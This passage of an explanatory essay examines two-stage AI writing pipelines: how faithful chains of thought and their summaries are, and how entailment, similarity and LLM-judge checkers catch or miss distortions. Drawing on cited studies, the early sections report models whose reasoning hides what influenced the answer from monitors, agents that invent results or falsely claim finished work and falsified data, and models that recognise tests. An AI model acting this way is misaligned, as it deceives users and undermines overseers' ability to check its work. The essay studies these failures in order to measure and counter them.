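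But Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks than earlier models did. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are nearly empty, and they contain less evidence of what influenced the answer. Astra is also much better at shaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked several models to follow rules such as alternating capital and small letters in their reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It answered correctly, but its reasoning described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug and contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

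One result for Astra complicates the pattern in Young's study. In a test named after the patient's opinion, OpenAI changed the prompt for some health questions and asked a monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. The influence was harder to detect in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra's reasoning often gave a justification that looked independent of the change. But Astra also acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss influence that the final answer discloses.

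Some researchers look for evidence outside both texts. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that tools reading the model's internal activity regularly found signs of concealment while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning contained none.

### Summaries of the reasoning

People who use commercial models often can't compare the two texts, because several developers hide the original reasoning and show only a summary. Summarising adds another wording stage, which can introduce its own distortions. Ronacher presumes that a simple model removes some details from closed models' reasoning and summarises the rest.

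Summarising makes sense because raw reasoning is often long and confusing. In Young's study it typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, or several pages. The admission that a hint decided the answer might take up only one sentence. A summariser meant to keep the main steps could drop that sentence and still write an accurate summary, much as happened with the rewritten hospital notes.

A general accuracy score would not reveal this. A better test would start with chains of thought known to mention a hint and count how many of their summaries still mention it. Anyone could run this test on an open-weight model with their own summariser. For a closed model, only the developer has the original reasoning to compare.

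The same test could cover doubts. If a summariser left out a closing doubt, readers would probably trust the answer more, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, and they would also believe they had checked the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI runs its monitors on the chains of thought themselves, not on the summaries, so the monitors may detect an admission in the reasoning that the user never sees.

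### Reports of finished work

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as web search and file storage. The user then relies on a final report to find out what happened. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose download tool does not work. Some agents make up the file's contents and present the job as done instead of reporting the failure.

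Misreported actions are easier to measure than hidden reasons, because software can log every tool use and researchers can compare the log with the system's report. OpenAI published two such measurements for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The simpler test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge in its final message that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. When OpenAI gave Astra simulated time limits ranging from four minutes to a year, its failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

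The other test looks for misleading statements in the final response to a coding task. These include false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, checked its work or is still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra.

OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in OpenAI's own products, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. The improvement is clearly large, but its exact size means little because the rates also depend on the details of the test. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test ten times as often as Astra. After a slight update to the tests, the published rates imply a ratio of almost 50.

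Results on more ordinary work are less flattering. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor check for 11 categories of misbehaviour. The monitor flagged minor problems in 13.62% of tasks with Astra, compared with 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's examples of minor problems are overstated confidence and exaggerated success, which mislead someone reading a report. But because the monitor covered so many categories, only some of the flags concern reports.

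Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found a rarer and more serious fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction. Asking the model to confirm its report may therefore not help unless training has rewarded honest confessions.

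Anthropic has also measured how its models describe their coding work. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and can't be compared with OpenAI's, since the two companies use different tests. They also depend heavily on what counts as dishonest. A user might mind a summary that invents a successful test much more than one that leaves out a failed test.

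Newer models are not always more honest. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A developer using such a model as a wording stage would control it through a system prompt, so a badly written instruction about tone or sales could do more damage than with an earlier model.

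### Models that recognise a test

All these rates come from tests, replayed tasks or simulations, and models increasingly recognise when they are in one. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves outside tests.

Anthropic looks for the same awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Users who read the model's reports need to know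 this, because a low rate of false reports is less reassuring if the model is more careful when it expects someone to check.

OpenAI tried to separate the two effects in its replayed coding tasks. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%, so the improvement does not seem to come from tasks that the models openly recognised as tests. But OpenAI found those tasks by reading the chain of thought, so it would have missed any that a model recognised as a test without writing that down.

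## Can a check hold the wording stage to the content?

A developer who doesn't trust a wording stage can compare its text with the content stage's output, then repair or reject the text if they differ. This comparison only tests whether the two match, so it can't show whether the content is right.

### Ways to compare two texts

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Small models trained to detect entailment label each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means the first text neither supports the second nor rules it out.

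A check that tests only whether the content entails the final text will miss omissions, because whatever is left after a deletion still follows from the original. In the invented drug trial, the settled counts entail "Fewer adults fell ill on the drug", so that sentence passes. The reverse check, which tests whether the text entails the content, fails it because neither the counts nor the remark about chance can be worked out from that sentence. A one-way check also stops a claim that has become more certain but passes one that has become less certain, because "the drug works" entails "the drug may work" but not the reverse.

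Requiring entailment in both directions would reject almost every summary, since summaries leave things out on purpose. The developer therefore has to mark which claims must be kept. Checking only for contradictions would miss added material, which can make a result neutral instead. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that makes texts less emotionally provocative. In one of its modes, only 3.6% of the rewrites contradicted the original, but 68.6% were neutral because the system had added material.

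Another method is to ask the same questions of both texts and compare the answers. A developer needs questions based on the content to catch omissions and questions based on the final text to catch additions. This method could also test what a reader would infer, as critics of separation suggest for the drug trial, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well that works.

Software can also split both texts into short claims and look for each claim in the other text, as Liu, Soni and Nguyen did with hospital notes. This shows which claims are missing, so someone can restore them. But a claim can be hard to interpret on its own. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), the entailment-based method often misjudged whether a text covered a claim, probably because it compared claims without their context.

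An approach that takes less compute is to limit how much the wording stage may change. This prevents wholesale rewriting but not small edits that reverse the meaning. Deleting "not" and the space after it takes four single-character edits, or about 2% of a 170-character passage.

Measuring similarity with embeddings has the same weakness. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard from a working system that blocks a rewrite if its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The guard approved all 56 harmful changes in the test. One changed the start of an instruction from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word, so the reversal can score higher.

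The last method is to have a person compare the versions. People can in principle notice any kind of distortion, but they often don't look closely. Users of the writing tool in *TreeWriter* (2026) found highlighted changes helpful, yet many accepted the AI's edits without inspecting them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Content entails the text | Changed facts, additions, firmer claims | Omissions, weaker claims |
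| Text entails the content | Changed facts, omissions, weaker claims | Additions, misleading emphasis |
| Same questions to both texts | Whatever the questions cover | Anything nobody asks about |
| Matching lists of claims | Changed facts, additions, omissions | Doubts left off the lists, implications, emphasis |
| Limits on editing | Wholesale rewriting | A deleted "not", a changed number |
| A person comparing versions | Potentially every kind | Whatever a hurried reader skips |

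### How accurate the checkers are

Automatic checkers can disagree widely about the same text. *Verify with Caution* (2025) includes a system whose error rate was 49% according to human labels. Six automatic checkers put it anywhere from 19% to 79%.

Language-model judges check claims much more accurately when they can see the source text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same claims with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

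Kumar and colleagues also tested a small entailment model. On answers based on retrieved documents, it found about as many errors as a language-model judge and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their source, it scored only 0.52. This is a serious weakness for checking a wording stage, because that stage is meant to paraphrase. Frias saw a similar failure in an entailment model that did well on one set of altered instructions but little better than chance on a separately written set.

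### Missing facts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice what a text leaves out. They took clinical notes of the kind AI systems write from recorded consultations, then removed a single fact, such as a drug allergy, from some and added or altered one in others. Each judge read the transcript and scored both the flawed note and an intact version.

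Across eight designs, the judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content. For omissions, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A real checker also has no intact version for comparison, and when the judges read single notes, none of the designs was useful for finding omissions. In two designs that also included a question about missing information, the judges flagged 40–42% of the incomplete notes but also 32% of the complete ones.

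Changing the prompt's wording or taking several votes helped little. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones, while a single prompt with the same instructions flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. Both methods had particular trouble when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note.

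This result favours a content stage that produces a list of claims over one that produces a draft. The judges in this study had to extract the facts from a conversation, whereas a two-stage system could pass its list straight to the checker. The wording stage could also leave a marker wherever it removed something. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were much better at identifying missing text when placeholders marked the gaps.

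A check also needs to separate important omissions from harmless ones. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a detector on summaries that clinicians had written before language models were widely used, to learn which sentences clinicians tend to keep. Across 25 hospital admissions, the detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per AI summary that clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system built from language models.

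People seem to catch omissions and factual errors more evenly, though not very reliably. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

### Changed certainty

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one expression of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges then decided whether each passage had kept its meaning. In the first test, the rest of the passage was unchanged. In the second, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the reworded passages and added a checklist to the judges' prompt, covering qualifications, frequency and similar features. The judges should have rejected every altered passage.

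| Judge | Approved, rest unchanged | Approved, rest reworded | Approved, reworded with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Rewording the surrounding text made the change much easier to overlook or dismiss as unimportant. DeepSeek identified a change from "often" to "always" in one passage but described it as minor and approved the passage. The checklist fixed most of these failures with almost no downside. But Kaliutau did not test it on faithful rewrites of whole passages, so it may reject many of those too. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

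*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) examined the notes that AI assistants store for later use. An assistant might be told that "someone said" Alice was promoted and store the promotion as a fact. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, missed 14 of 20 misleading notes, often because they still contained the main claim.

Kwon's alternative compares words in the two texts. It found 19 of the 20 misleading notes, though about one in four of its alarms was false. Word lists work well for "not" and similar terms, since English has few of them. In tests on other texts, the lists found 94% of negations, but 66% of hedges and only 49% of attributions such as "sources say". On notes with deliberately unusual phrasing, the model judge found 92% and the word lists 58%.

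There seems to be no comparable test for added implications or for misleading emphasis like "the drug halves the risk".

### What a check could achieve

Suppose a text contains 20 claims, and each has a 0.99 chance of surviving the rewrite. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Now suppose a check catches and correctly repairs nine errors in ten. The chance that a claim ends up wrong falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the chance that all 20 are right is:

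0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The result is sensitive to the starting figure. In *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited brain-scan reports, and 95% of the reports in one collection and 97% in another still agreed with the original on whether any change had occurred. If each of 20 independent claims had a 95% chance of surviving, all 20 would survive 36% of the time without a check and 90% of the time with the same check.

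The first of the calculation's two independence assumptions is that an error in one claim doesn't make errors in others more likely. In practice errors often cluster, as in the editing tests by Laban and colleagues, where a few large failures caused most of the damage. If errors came five at a time at the same average rate, about 96% of texts would be intact before any check, but the other 4% would be badly damaged.

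The other assumption, that the checker is as likely to catch the errors this wording stage makes as any others, matters more for the check. If the two models share a bias, the checker will tend to miss the errors that bias produces. Suppose half the errors come from a shared bias and the checker catches none of those. It still catches nine in ten of the rest, so the chance that all 20 claims are right is about 90%, not 98%. If every error came from the shared bias, the chance would stay at 82%, and passing the check would give false assurance.

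A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the checker on errors planted at random. The checker might well catch 90% of them, because random errors don't reflect the wording stage's bias.

### Evidence of shared errors

Models do make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this was especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites one set of tests in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it was not told the source.

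A judge's beliefs can also override the text it is supposed to use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. On science questions, using a random wrong answer reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Newer models may therefore have less of this problem.

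If a wording stage silently inverts a claim it rejects, such as the advice to put infants to sleep on their stomachs, a checker with the same belief may accept the change because the new sentence is true. Comparing the two models' verdicts would not expose the error, since they agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect.

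### Using a different model as the checker

The obvious remedy is to use a checker with different training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge problems with known answers. Checking solutions with a model from another family improved accuracy more than having a model check its own, but the benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. The study did not test checking rewrites.

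Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Reviews by a weaker outside model were no better than the original model's own. Song also could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

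The closest evidence on rewriting is *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026). One OpenAI model rewrote paragraphs of research papers to make them more convincing, and another checked whether the claims had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample and agreed with the OpenAI checker 86.6% of the time. One of the researchers then examined 30 edits that the OpenAI checker had accepted and Claude had rejected, and judged 13 invalid. The checker from another company therefore caught real errors that the first had missed, but it also rejected many valid edits. This comparison can't detect errors that both checkers missed.

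### Showing the evidence to each stage

Some designs give the wording stage the evidence as well as the draft. In *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), an editor receives both for a scan report and returns a short list of changes, each with its supporting evidence. Software applies the changes and leaves the other sentences untouched, so a reviewer has only a few changes to inspect.

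In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32% of questions correctly with no source material, 78% with half of it, 93% with all of it and only 20% with irrelevant material. No one seems to have run an equivalent test on a wording stage, with and without the evidence behind its draft. Supplying that evidence also lets the wording stage reopen questions that the content stage settled. In a medical system that must withhold a diagnosis, the evidence could include the facts that the wording stage must not reveal.

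The checker's need for evidence is clearer. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback instead raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%.

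The checker may not need the whole source, since with only the most relevant 11% it still found 98% of the errors it found with all of it. Extra material can even make a checker less precise. When a judge of news summaries was given a correct reference summary along with the article, it lost most of the precision it had gained from the article.

### Checking after the last rewrite

A check run before the final rewrite can't catch errors the rewrite introduces. The factual check should therefore come last, and any repair it prompts needs its own check. Kwon's system, for example, sends repaired notes back through the original test. Yang and Wang checked each edited paragraph separately, then checked the whole paper after combining the edits, because changes that are acceptable alone may conflict.

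Their results also suggest checking text in small pieces. None of their 28 early rewrites of whole papers passed, often because the model had altered hedges or presented planned work as finished. When it rewrote single paragraphs, 70.5% passed. This doesn't show that the model was more careful with paragraphs, because a longer text has more places to fail. At that pass rate, ten independent paragraphs would all pass only about 3% of the time. Checking each paragraph separately still helps, because a developer can keep the ones that pass and restore the originals of those that fail.

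The case for checking last rests on this reasoning, because no experiment seems to have compared the same system with the check before the wording stage and with the check after it.

### Telling readers what changed

A system can also report its changes so that readers can judge them. Kwon's tool labels each one, for example as a dropped attribution or a strengthened claim. It also lists the kinds of change it cannot detect, because readers might otherwise take a short report to mean that nothing else changed.

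The writing tool in *Beyond the Chat* (2023) shows each proposed edit in place and warns the writer if it adds new information. GPT-4 generated the warnings, which agreed with the researchers' own labels for 97.5% of 200 edits. Warnings of this kind may be among the more reliable ones, because recognising that information is new is easier than establishing whether it is true. They don't cover omissions, and a writer may still accept an edit without checking it.

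Readers of a finished text usually can't see the earlier version, and telling them more about how the text was made may lower their trust in it. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) reports that readers trusted news articles less when a detailed notice explained how the newsroom had used AI than when a single line mentioned it. The lower trust may be warranted, but a publisher may be reluctant to accept it.

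Those notices described the use of AI in general. A notice that a system had removed a claim, or made one less certain, would give readers something more specific to act on. No one seems to have tested whether such notices help readers reach more accurate beliefs. Researchers could show people the drug trial's results without the remark about chance, tell half of them that a caveat is missing, and ask everyone how sure they are that the drug works.
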